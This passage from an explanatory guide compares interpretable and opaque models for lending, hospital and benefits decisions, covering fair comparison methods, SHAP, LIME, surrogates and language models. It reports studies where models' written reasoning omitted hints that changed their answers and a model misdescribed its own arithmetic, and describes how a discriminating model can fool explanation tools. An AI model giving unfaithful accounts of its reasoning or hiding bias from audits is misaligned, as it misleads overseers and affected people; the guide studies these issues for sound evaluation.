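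The size of the fall is also misleading. The network scored 0.954 on its training cases, which a large network can partly memorise. Some of the fall would have appeared on new patients from 2008–2014, even with no change in the hospital. Lukas would have needed to keep some patients from that period out of training and test the network on them to separate memorisation from distribution shift.

The developer should compare how well the models do on later data, and use the fall from the training score only as a warning not to trust that score. Stability is useful because a hospital can plan around a model whose performance it can predict, but a model that guesses by coin toss is also stable, with an AUC of 0.5 every year.

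Logistic regression used nine features that experts chose, while the network used every numeric feature available, so the network's lead might come from its extra information, its complexity or both. One of the nine features was the length of stay in intensive care, which nobody knows when a patient arrives, so neither AUC shows how well a model would work at admission.

Lukas's other test is better evidence for simple models. It used 1.35 million loans from the American lender LendingClub and trained the models on those from 2011–2012. On loans from 2015–2016, the AUC of a neural network designed for tabular data was 0.039 lower than on its training data, while the AUC of a logistic regression with eight features was 0.020 higher. Lukas's figures imply that the simple model had the higher AUC on the later loans, about 0.69 or more against 0.68. However, one of its eight features was the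 interest rate, which lenders usually set partly from their own estimate of the risk, so some of the simple model's accuracy may have come from LendingClub's assessment.

#### The Regime Index

Lukas offers a checklist, the Regime Index, for predicting when simple models will do better. A task scores a point for each of these:

- The relationships in the data change within two to five years.
- Models don't transfer between institutions without retraining.
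- There are fewer than 100 cases for each number needed to describe the problem.
- The recorded outcome is a rough stand-in for the real one.
- People don't know what causes the outcome, or can't build that knowledge into a model.

The score can include half points. A total of 3 or more calls for a simple model, 1.5 to 2.5 calls for a test, and 1 or less allows a complex model. Any task whose relationships change over time needs at least a test. Fraud detection at the benefits agency would probably score 3 or more, because fraudsters adapt, investigators' findings record fraud imperfectly, and the causes of fraud are poorly understood.

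The index agreed with the better type of model in 13 of 15 fields, but five of the 15, including board games and protein structure, are fields where complex models were already known to excel. In the other ten, Lukas usually chose the winner by stability. If the winner is chosen by results on the new data instead, the simple model wins six, ties one and loses three. That is still a respectable record for simple models and a good reason to test on later data whenever the index is high, but it is too mixed for the index to replace the test.

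### How to run a fair comparison

Lukas recommends training a simple model designed by experts and a complex model on the same data, then comparing them on data from changed conditions. He recommends adopting the complex model only if it performs better by more than a set amount.

1. **Set the measure and the margin first.** The margin is the largest gap that the developer would accept in the interpretable model, and it should be smaller where the harm is more severe. A developer who has already seen a gap of three points can too easily decide that three is acceptable, or that it isn't.
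2. **Put equal effort into both models.** Both should have access to the same information, including any features that experts designed. If the developer tries 200 versions of the boosted trees, one quick logistic regression is not a fair opponent. It is worth recording the hours and the number of versions for each.
3. **Keep the test cases separate.** Nobody should use them for training, for tuning or for choosing features. Related cases belong together, as when Pollack and colleagues kept both kidneys from a donor in the same group.
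4. **Test on later data and in another place.** A hospital could train on patients from 2021–2024, tune on 2025 and test on 2026, then repeat the test at a hospital that supplied no training data.
5. **Compare subgroups.** The developer should apply the threshold that staff will use and count the mistakes in each group, particularly the one that would suffer most from them.
6. **Check calibration.** Among people whom the model gives a 10% risk, about 10% should have the outcome. A model that doubled everyone's risk would keep the same AUC, but a hospital that treated everyone above 10% would then treat people whose real risk was just over 5%.
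7. **Calculate an uncertainty interval for the gap.** The developer can draw a new sample of the same size from the test cases, allowing repeats, and measure the gap between the two models on it. After 1,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval.

If the whole interval is below the margin, the interpretable model is accurate enough by the standard the developer set. If the whole interval is above the margin, the opaque model is more accurate by an amount that matters. If the margin falls inside the interval, the test is inconclusive and the developer needs more data.

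### Turning a gap into people

Suppose a hospital wants to know which of its next 10,000 patients will deteriorate, and 500 of them will. Its staff can respond to 1,000 alerts, so the developer allows each model 1,000 alerts and counts how many of the 500 patients it identifies.

| | Opaque model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients caught | 400 (80%) | 385 (77%) |
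| Patients missed | 100 | 115 |
| False alarms | 600 | 615 |

The interpretable model misses 15 more patients than the opaque one. This number is easier to discuss with doctors and patients than a difference in AUC.

One is how certain the 15 is. Suppose the opaque model alone caught 40 patients and the interpretable model alone caught 25, while on the other 435 they were both right or both wrong. The uncertainty comes from the 65 patients on whom they differed. The standard error of the difference is about √65, or 8, so the 95% interval is roughly

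15 ± 1.96 × 8 = −1 to 31 patients

The true gap could be close to zero or twice as large as it looked. If the hospital had set a margin of 10 patients per 10,000, this test could not show whether the gap exceeded it. If a test on 40,000 patients showed the same pattern, the interval would narrow to between 7 and 23 per 10,000, which still includes 10. With 160,000 patients it would be about 11 to 19, and the hospital could conclude that the gap exceeded its margin. Few hospitals have that many patients to test on, so a developer may have to decide without knowing whether a small gap is real.

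The 15 extra misses may also be concentrated in one group of patients. Suppose 100 of the 500 patients are over 85, and 12 of the 15 extra misses are among them. The opaque model catches 80 of these older patients and the interpretable model only 68. Among the other 400, the two models catch 320 and 317. The hospital would then have a serious problem with one age group and almost none elsewhere, and might be able to solve it by adding a feature to the interpretable model that matters mainly in old age.

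The hospital can also miss fewer patients by checking more alerts. If the interpretable model would catch 400 patients with 1,100 alerts, staff would make 100 more checks instead of missing 15 more patients. At ten minutes per check, that is about 17 hours of staff time for every 10,000 patients.

Not every missed alert causes harm. If a timely alert prevents serious harm for one in five of the patients it catches, missing 15 patients means about three more people are seriously harmed. The hospital can weigh that against the harm it expects to prevent by reading the model, for example by finding mistakes like the one about asthma. The harm prevented is usually much harder to estimate, but leaving it out would treat it as zero.

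## Testing whether explanations can make an opaque model acceptable

If the opaque model is clearly more accurate, the developer may want to keep it and explain its results with a separate method. The ICO accepts this only if the explanation tools are sufficient for the risks of the use and give people meaningful information about why they got a result. It suggests fidelity as the main goal. It also expects developers to tell staff and the people affected that the tools' explanations are incomplete.

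Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on its purpose. A rough account of a model may be enough to help an engineer find a defect, but a letter refusing someone a loan has to give the real reasons.

### How the main tools work

To build a surrogate, the developer runs the opaque model *f* on many cases and trains a simple model *g* to predict its outputs instead of the real outcomes. If the outputs are scores, a common measure of fidelity is

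R² = 1 − Σ(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² / Σ(*f*(*x*) − average output)²

The measure is 1 when the surrogate matches the opaque model perfectly and 0 when it gives everyone the average output. ICO's *Supplementary models* recommends this measure but notes that surrogates often miss how features combine, because they have to be simple enough to read.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes a surrogate for a single case. The software randomly alters an applicant's answers to create artificial cases, runs the opaque model on them, and looks for the simple model *g*, usually a linear one, that minimises

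Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

Each *z* is an artificial case, and its weight π(*z*) is larger the closer it is to the real applicant. Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. A linear model can work here because a small enough piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight. The ICO warns that there is no settled way to decide how small the piece should be, and that this choice affects how reliable the explanation is.

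Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a prize among players who won it together. Here the players are features, and the prize is the difference between the applicant's output and the output for a reference case. The best-known software for this is SHAP. With *d* features, the share of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other features. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The software starts from the reference case, switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, records how much the output changes when feature *i* is switched, and averages that change over every possible order.

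The bank's boosted-tree model gave the refused applicant a 12% risk of default. Suppose the reference is someone with the same missed payment but a longer time in the job and lower card use. Those two features can be put in only two orders.

| Time in job | Card limits in use | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30% | 6% |
| 4 months | 30% | 7% |
| 3 years | 90% | 8% |
| 4 months | 90% | 12% |

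Changing the job first adds 1 percentage point (6% to 7%), and changing it second adds 4 (8% to 12%).

job = (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5

card use = (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5

The two shares add up to 6 percentage points, the whole difference between 12% and 6%. The method splits the 3 extra points from the combination equally between the two features.

The equal split is a convention, but Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this formula meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes anything gets nothing, and the shares for two games combined are the sums of the shares for each. These conditions don't determine which reference the bank should use. If the reference applicant had also been in the job for only four months, the job's share would be 0 and card use would get 5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey,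 2026) shows the same dependence on the reference with a model that multiplies two numbers, and concludes that both answers are correct for their respective comparisons. A bank that reports Shapley values therefore needs to say whom it compared the applicant with.

A counterfactual is a changed version of the case that would have got a different decision. The bank could look for one by solving

minimise distance(*x*, *x*′) so that *f*(*x*′) < 8%

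where *x* is the applicant's answers, *x*′ is the altered set and 8% is the bank's limit. Because the bank runs the real model on *x*′, the statement is exactly true for that case. The bank still has to decide how to measure distance and exclude changes nobody can make, such as becoming younger. The ICO notes that there may be so many possible counterfactuals that the chosen few seem arbitrary. They also reveal little about harmful combinations of features elsewhere in the model, so it advises using them alongside other tools.

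### Rudin's objection

Rudin argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because otherwise the developer could use the explanation and discard the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones. Engineers also have to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

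An explanation can also be accurate and still leave out what matters. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that most affected an image classifier's result. In Rudin's example, one photograph of a dog produces essentially the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". A person who saw only the first map might think it explained why the network recognised the dog. Rudin would rather call such outputs "summary statistics" or "trends" than explanations.

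The objection is convincing against a surrogate meant to stand in for the whole model, but much weaker against an explanation that makes a limited claim. For example, "We would have approved your loan if you had been using 30% of your card limits" is true of the boosted trees, although nobody could rebuild them from it. Similarly, a list of Shapley values is useful if it leads an engineer to discover that a database stores missing heart rates as zero, even if some of the values are slightly off. The developer should write down the purpose of each explanation before choosing a tool, because otherwise there is no standard to test the explanation against.

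Rudin also says that people who cannot trust the explanations cannot trust the model either, but this doesn't follow if they have other evidence about the model. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* argues that astronomers can show that an opaque method is reliable without explaining it, provided they train it on varied data, track its biases and first test it where other methods have already given answers. Decisions about people often can't be independently checked in this way. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so if the explanations are poor, it has less other evidence that the model is reliable.

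### The ProPublica surrogate

The dispute over COMPAS shows what can go wrong when people mistake a surrogate for the model it imitates. According to Rudin, ProPublica's surrogate was linear and depended on race, and the journalists concluded that COMPAS also depended on race, even after accounting for age and criminal history. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and Rudin thinks it may not depend on race except through race's correlation with those two features.

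A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a secret tool scores people by age alone, giving 8 points at age 20, 3 at age 30 and 2 at age 40. In the available data, everyone in group A is 20 or 40 and everyone in group B is 30. An outsider fits a linear surrogate and gets

score = 12 − 0.3 × age + 2 (if in group A)

The surrogate reproduces every score in the data, so its R² is 1, but it adds two points for belonging to group A, which the tool ignores. A straight line cannot follow the curve in the age scores, and group membership makes up the difference. Entering a 30-year-old from group A would expose the mistake, because the tool would give 3 points and the surrogate 5. That test requires being able to run the tool, which ProPublica could not do.

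Rudin's criticism does not rule out racial bias in COMPAS. ProPublica also found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had rated black people as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Researchers still disagree about what that implies for fairness, but the comparison uses only scores and outcomes, so it doesn't depend on the surrogate. A tool can ignore race and still make more mistakes about one group, for instance by relying on past arrests. A developer who wants to know whether a model treats groups differently should compare its actual decisions and mistakes across groups instead of using a surrogate.

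### Disagreement, concealment and instability

Explanation methods often rank the same features differently. Sarpong and Commey summarise the best-known study, first released in 2022, in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) adds that practitioners could not reliably resolve these disagreements.

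Later work helps explain this result. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to methods that use different references or different ways of "removing" a feature, and so measure different things. Low agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a broken method than it first seemed. It is still a problem for a refused applicant, because a bank could choose whichever defensible set of reasons looked best. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* reports that even a single method, SHAP, can give different explanations for two models whose predictions agree, so a bank that switched models could change the reasons in its letters without changing any decision.

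A dishonest developer can also exploit the artificial cases that LIME and some versions of SHAP create. These often combine answers that no real person would give, such as being 19 years old and having spent 25 years in the same job. In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed that someone could train a model to discriminate against real people while LIME and SHAP produced innocent-looking explanations. For example, a lending tool could detect unrealistic applications, score those by income, and score the rest by race. The explanations would mostly describe how the tool scores the artificial cases.

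Researchers have since developed versions of Shapley values that use only realistic combinations of features. According to Sarpong and Commey, this deals with the cause, but it usually requires another model to generate the realistic cases, and the developer has to check that model too. A simpler defence is to compare the tool's decisions on real applications from different groups, which involves no artificial cases. The danger is greatest for an organisation that buys a model from a supplier. A developer who built the model has little reason to rig the explanations, but can still get misleading ones by accident, because nobody trained the model to behave sensibly for people who could not exist.

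Explanations can also change when nothing important about the case has changed. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested 120 cases by making the feature values coarser, as when a bank records income in bands. With three bands per feature, about 5% of SHAP's total attribution typically moved between features, enough to reorder the middle of the ranking but not the top. With five or more bands, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between repeated runs on identical data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also found LIME less stable than SHAP on synthetic data.

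These results are reassuring for an engineer who wants to know the one or two most important features. They are less reassuring for a US lender that gives four reasons for a refusal, because the fourth may depend on how the lender rounded the applicant's income.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

The best recent evidence in favour of explanations comes from a September 2026 study by Selbæk and Hammer. They tested explanations by making predictions from them, since a good explanation should contain enough information to reproduce the model's outputs. They turned each explanation into one curve per feature, then predicted the output for each new case by adding up the values read from the curves. They did not adjust the curves to match the model's outputs better, so a good result had to come from the explanation.

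The test used 13 public datasets and four families of opaque model. Besides SHAP and LIME, it covered partial dependence, which is the model's average output when one feature is set to each value in turn, and accumulated local effects, which adds up the effects of small changes in a feature.

| Source of the curves | Match with the opaque model (R²) | Prediction of real outcomes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
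| SHAP | 0.80 | 0.895 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.71 | 0.870 |
| Partial dependence | 0.70 | 0.890 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.845 |

The predictor built from SHAP came close to the opaque models' average AUC of 0.917. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, R² fell below zero for all four methods, which confirms that the curves held real information. LIME's low R² came partly from curves that were too flat, and rose to 0.76 after rescaling. SHAP's lead also depends on the data, since partial dependence was slightly better where the researchers made the features independent.

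Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's position, because a developer could keep the accuracy of the opaque model and lose little of what an interpretable model would have shown. They accept that the debate also depends on whether people can audit and contest decisions, which their test does not measure.

The results seem less favourable to opaque models than that when the question is which model to choose. A plain linear model, which nobody would offer as an explanation of a neural network, predicted the real outcomes about as well as these curves did, so two models can have similar AUCs while working quite differently. R² is more informative here, and by that measure even the SHAP curves leave a fifth of the variation in the opaque model's outputs unexplained. Much of that variation comes from the way features combine, which the method misses because it adds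 up one curve per feature. Those combinations are probably also why the opaque models were more accurate, in which case the explanation leaves out the developer's reason for choosing an opaque model. A developer who is satisfied with what the curves show could instead train an additive model, which predicted outcomes slightly better than the SHAP curves and needs no separate explanation.

The study also provides little evidence about individual letters, because the curves average over many people and an applicant needs the reasons in her own case. Selbæk and Hammer did not measure fidelity near a decision threshold, and they left out a credit dataset because most of its columns held yes–no answers, which are common in real applications. Their results support using such curves for an overview of a model with mostly numerical features.

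### A test plan

The bank or agency should set a pass mark for each test before running it, based on what the explanation will be used for. The tests below suit models that output scores or categories, but a language model's written account of its own reasoning needs different tests.

The first measure to check is overall fidelity, the share of decisions on which a surrogate agrees with the opaque model. If the two agree on 95% of 100,000 decisions, 5,000 people could receive reasons that point to the opposite of the decision they got. Agreement on the other 95,000 doesn't prove that the reasons are right either, as the age example showed.

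The percentage of agreement can also be almost meaningless when one result is rare. The benefits agency's model flags 5% of claims, so a surrogate that never flagged any would agree with it 95% of the time and explain none of the flags. The agency should measure fidelity separately for the claims its model flags.

Fidelity near the threshold needs its own test, because a small error in a score changes the decision only for people close to the threshold. Suppose the bank's 5,000 disagreements are distributed as follows.

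| Predicted risk | Applicants | Different answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% to 10% | 10,000 | 4,000 | 60% |
| Below 6% or above 10% | 90,000 | 1,000 | 98.9% |
| **All** | **100,000** | **5,000** | **95%** |

For applicants near the 8% limit, the surrogate is not much better than a coin toss. These applicants are also the most likely to get a different result if a mistake is corrected or something small changes.

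To test stability, the developer can explain the same case 20 times with different random numbers, then make trivial changes to it, such as adding one euro to the applicant's income. In both tests, the developer checks whether the reasons that would appear in the letter change. If they vary between runs on the unchanged case, using more artificial cases may help. If they change with the extra euro while the prediction hardly moves, the bank should not use them in letters.

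Sarpong and Commey propose a sensible order for checking whether explanation methods agree. The developer first makes sure that both methods explain the same output and group the features in the same way, then compares their references and ways of removing a feature. Next, the developer runs each method with a larger sample to see how much of the difference is random error. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a disagreement, which the developer can then investigate by changing the disputed feature in real cases and running the model again.

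The last test uses a planted defect. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text, in which researchers add a known shortcut to the training data, confirm that the model has learned it, and see whether the explanation method ranks it near the top. The benefits agency could do this with a copy of its data:

1. Change the labels so that claims from one office count as fraud far more often.
2. Train a copy of the model, and confirm that changing only the office changes its output.
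3. Give the explanations to staff who do not know about the defect, and ask them what looks wrong.
4. Repeat with other defects, including one that appears only when two features combine, and with some clean copies to count false alarms.

If staff find 18 of 20 single-feature defects but only 3 of 20 combined ones, the agency learns that its tools are likely to miss combined defects. The test also measures how well staff use the explanations, which a fidelity score cannot do.

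Developers should be careful with ready-made scores of explanation quality. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether six measures rated the intact version better. Faithfulness correlation did so 98% of the time, and their own rebuilding test did so 97% of the time. But two measures that favor explanations that concentrate on a few features rated the damaged version better about two-thirds of the time. Another measure, infidelity, usually rated explanations with shuffled values better. A developer can run the same check on any score before relying on it.

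### The staff, skill and time this takes

The third consideration in the 2021 rule is whether the team has the resources to explain an opaque model. According to the ICO, a team should use such a model only if its organisation can design and run it responsibly, and should be clear about who is responsible for checking the explanations. The people who rely on the model in their daily work also need training. In *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), the ICO expects them to use the supplementary tools when they cannot interpret the model directly.

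ITPro's *Businesses blame lack of resources for not explaining AI decisions* reports interim findings from 2019 by the ICO and the Turing Institute that businesses trying to explain AI decisions had more trouble with logistics and resources than with technology. The tools have improved since then, but someone still has to choose the reference, notice unrealistic cases, recognise a reason that makes no sense in lending or benefits work, and turn the results into plain letters. Planted defects work best when one person adds them and another looks for them.

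The guidance doesn't specify how many hours to allow, but a bank can make a rough estimate. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its letters give a wrong reason. It must then check about 300 letters and find no mistakes, by the rule for failure-free trials. At 20 minutes a letter, the check takes 100 hours. If the bank retrains its model every three months and repeats the check each time, it needs 400 hours a year for this test alone.

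Computing time can also matter. Exact Shapley values for 20 features require the model's output for about a million (2²⁰) combinations. If each output takes a thousandth of a second, explaining the decision for one applicant takes 17 minutes, and explaining 100,000 takes more than three years on a single processor. A faster exact method exists for tree-based models, including the bank's boosted trees. For other models, the software usually has to sample the combinations, and the team has to measure the resulting error.

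Simple programming mistakes can also make explanations wrong. Selbæk and Hammer found that a popular version of LIME stores its results for numerical predictions in two places with opposite signs. Reading the obvious one reversed every explanation, so a feature that raised the prediction appeared to lower it. They now guard against this by running LIME on a model whose output is known to rise with one feature and checking that the sign is positive. A team that didn't think to do this could send out thousands of letters with the reasons reversed.

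An organisation that buys its model needs the supplier's cooperation, as well as its own staff, to carry out these tests. Most of them require running the model thousands of times on altered cases, and the planted-defect test requires retraining it. The buyer should secure the right to both in the contract, because without them it cannot check the explanations.

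## Judging a language model as a candidate

Language models belong with the opaque candidates, although the fluent reasons they give make them look more explainable than a forest of decision trees. They are also among the hardest candidates to test, because the organisation using them often has access only through a supplier's service. They have become an easy default for work that scoring models used to do, because the organisation doesn't have to train anything. A bank can paste a loan application into a language model, ask whether to lend, and receive a decision with several paragraphs of reasons. Hospitals and benefits agencies can do the same.

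### Why written reasons do not make a model interpretable

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. A network with billions of parameters calculates a score *z* for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The temperature, *T*, sets how random the choice is. The same process produces both the refusal and the sentence "I recommend refusal because of the short employment history", and nobody can follow the calculation behind either.

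Reasons that a language model gives after its answer cannot have affected that answer. Reasoning that it writes before the answer, usually called a chain of thought, can affect the answer because the model generates each token from the ones before it. But the model also uses the original file to generate every token, so the file can influence the answer in ways that don't appear in the reasoning.

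The outcome can also change when nothing about the applicant has. Suppose "approve" has a score of 2 and "refuse" has 1.2. At a temperature of 1, the model approves in 69% of runs and refuses in 31%, so two runs on the same file disagree 43% of the time. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the answer with the higher score, so the result is more or less repeatable, but a change in wording can still reverse it. If a differently worded question, or a covering letter in clumsier English, lowers the score for "approve" to 1, the model refuses the applicant.

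Updates are a third source of change. If the supplier replaces the model behind its service, the bank will have tested a model it no longer uses. The bank can ask for a fixed version or run a downloadable model on its own computers. It should also keep, say, 1,000 old applications and rerun them after every change. If 30 decisions change, the bank would struggle to give those 30 people an honest reason. A points score doesn't have this problem, since the same answers always add up to the same total.

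### Planting a hidden influence

To check a model's stated reasoning, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint in 2025. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%.

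Both models are old now, and the rates depend on the details of the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) also uses six kinds of hint, but words them more bluntly. One cites a Stanford professor, another refers to an answer the model supposedly gave earlier, and another claims to come from unauthorised access to the answer key. For each question, all six hints point to the same randomly chosen wrong answer, so that no hint has the advantage of a more tempting one. The paper warns that blunt wording may make a model both more likely to follow a hint and more likely to mention it in its reasoning. If so, models could fail to mention an influence that isn't worded as a hint, such as the tone of a letter, more often than these tests suggest.

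*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the usual reading of such results. Its tests used the professor hint on three small models, and it argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Reasoning can also mention a hint that had no real effect on it, so searching the text for the hint is a crude measure of faithfulness.

A finer test is to stop the reasoning after a given sentence and let the model finish it many times, as in *Thought Branches* (2025). If 30% of the continuations reach the hinted answer when the reasoning is stopped just before a sentence, and 80% do when it is stopped just after, that sentence mattered. This test can distinguish a hint that causes one obvious error from a hint that slightly biases all the reasoning that follows.

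The objection is fair when the reader is an engineer, who can learn a lot from an incomplete explanation, but such an explanation helps a loan applicant much less. Suppose a loan officer's note in the file, "looks risky to me", changed the model's decision from approval to refusal, and the bank's letter mentions only the applicant's four months in her job. The letter leaves out what she most needs to dispute. A US lender would also have failed to give the principal reason, and an EU lender would have trouble showing that it had described the principles "actually applied". In a hospital, the omitted factor might be a colleague's guess in the referral letter. If the model's explanation mentions only the fever and the rash, the doctor may count the colleague's opinion twice, once from the letter and once from the model's output.

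The bank can run the same test on its own files. It takes 500 applications that the model approves, adds the officer's note to each, and counts the new refusals. It also reruns the 500 without the note, because sampling alone may produce some refusals. If the note causes 60 refusals and the reasoning mentions it in 15, then 45 letters would omit the cause. The bank finds only the influences it thinks of planting.

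The bank can still change one fact and run the real model again, as it did with the boosted trees, but it has to repeat each run many times. It might find that the model refuses an applicant in 17 of 20 runs when the application gives four months in the job, and in 3 of 20 when it gives three years. That result is true and useful to an engineer, but awkward to put in a letter to an applicant who received one of the 17 refusals.

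### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also examine the numbers inside the network instead of its output text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* why the common tools may fail to identify causes. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some fact from those numbers, such as an applicant's sex. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. A sparse autoencoder breaks the numbers down into features that people can often label, but a feature with a convincing label may not play a separate part in the calculation.

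Intervening on the network gives better evidence. If engineers weaken the feature that seems to represent sex and a refusal becomes an approval, they have evidence that the decision depended on sex, which the written reasons may well have omitted. If the decision doesn't change, they learn less, because the network may also represent sex elsewhere.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used such methods to trace how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For a single loan or diagnosis, these methods can sometimes confirm a particular suspicion, but they can't yet supply a complete list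 of reasons. They also require access to the network's internal numbers, which a bank using a supplier's service usually lacks.

### Language models built to be interpretable

Madsen and colleagues, who work at Guide Labs, would rather build the explanation into training. Their Steerling-8B has eight billion parameters and a layer of concepts just before the output. They prepared a library of over 33,000 concepts and trained software to label text with them. The score for each possible token is then an exact sum:

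*z* = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

A user can see how much each named concept contributed, and can strengthen or suppress one without retraining the model.

Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size. Those models used between 2 and 16 times as much computing in training, so the difference reflects both Steerling-8B's interpretable design and its smaller amount of training compute. When Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer across a wide range of compute levels, the layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale.

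The meaning of the sum is less certain. As with concept models for images, nobody can follow how the network estimates each concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) warn in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the estimates can also carry other information. An estimate labelled "unstable employment" might also reflect the applicant's age.

The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that requiring a model to decide only through named concepts often lowers accuracy, because the list of concepts may lack something the task needs. Many designs therefore add a side channel that carries other information. An official's correction can then fail. If the official lowers the value for "unstable employment", the refusal can stand because the same information also passed through the side channel. *The Standard Interpretable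 Model* (2026) compares four small designs on the same underlying network, including one designed to keep the side channel consistent with the concepts so that corrections work.

A bank should treat a model like Steerling-8B as an opaque model with better tools than most. The bank would have to measure the loss in accuracy on its own decisions, since an average over general benchmarks is weak evidence of how the model would perform in lending.

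### The Microsoft diagnosis study

The best case for using a language model comes from medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that its MAI-DxO system was right on 83% of very hard simulated cases, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians without those materials scored 22%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

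*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the design. The researchers turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. A person or a model starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the full case and releases only the findings requested. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five roles, with tasks such as listing the most likely diseases and looking for evidence against the leading one.

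In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, OpenAI's o3 model ordered a brain scan and other tests costing US$3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. With the five roles, the system asked about hand sanitiser first and reached the right answer for US$795. Nori and colleagues also held back the 56 most recent cases, most of them published after the models' training data ended. The system did about as well on those, so it was not simply recalling published answers.

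Still, the simulation leaves out a good deal of ordinary medicine:

- Nobody in the 304 cases was healthy or had a minor complaint, so the researchers could not measure false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people come in with headaches and two have a rare brain infection. A system that wrongly suspected the infection in 3% of the others would send about 30 people for needless tests.
- When a player ordered a test that the real doctors had not, the second model invented a result to fit the case. Physicians who checked 508 of its responses found problems with only eight, but real results are sometimes wrong or contradictory.
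- No patient was in pain, forgot a symptom or got worse while waiting for a scan.
- The physicians were generalists working alone, who in practice could have referred a baffling case to a specialist.

In April 2026 a team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI model on real patients' cases from the hospital's emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the team graded the model's diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. The model was right or close in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

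London's argument calls for evidence of how well a system works in its intended use, and that evidence should come next. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, reports that Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess will test MAI-DxO on triage in emergency waiting rooms. Patients are expected to use the system while physicians assess them independently, but in October Microsoft had not yet given a start date.

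A points-based score cannot choose among thousands of diseases, so for open-ended diagnosis there may be no interpretable candidate worth comparing with a language model. A doctor can also often check a suggested diagnosis with a blood test or a scan, without knowing how the model reached it, whereas a loan officer has no such test for a prediction that someone will default.

### Ordinary risk prediction

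The case for a language model is much weaker where a simple score already exists. *REACT-LLM* (2025) compares 15 language models with conventional ones on seven clinical prediction tasks, using three measures. A language model came out ahead on only one measure of one task, with 0.854 against 0.847 for a random forest. Logistic regression was consistently among the best conventional models. The language models had to answer directly from a prompt, while the conventional models had learned from past patients. An organisation that wanted to avoid training a language model would use one this way, so the comparison is realistic, though it may seem unfair. Stronger language models have appeared since, so a developer should repeat the comparison with a current one.

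A small test can make a model look better or worse than it is. *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (2026) reports that logistic regression predicts heart disease with 84.1% accuracy, and it tests its language models on 30 patients. One patient therefore changes a language model's accuracy by more than three percentage points. The regression's figure apparently comes from a different test, because 84.1% is not a possible score on 30 patients. The paper still concludes that language models are preferable in practice because they can work from a description without exact laboratory values. But a description of someone's illness is also sensitive, and leaving out blood pressure removes information that helps predict the disease.

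*Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) used linear regressions to imitate two language models from 2024. The researchers made up 20,000 patients described by 19 risk factors for stroke, asked the models for each patient's ten-year risk, and trained one regression on each model's answers. They then tested the regressions on real people in UK data, using the C-index, a version of AUC that takes account of who has a stroke first. The regressions scored 0.713 and 0.712, and neither differed significantly from an established stroke score.

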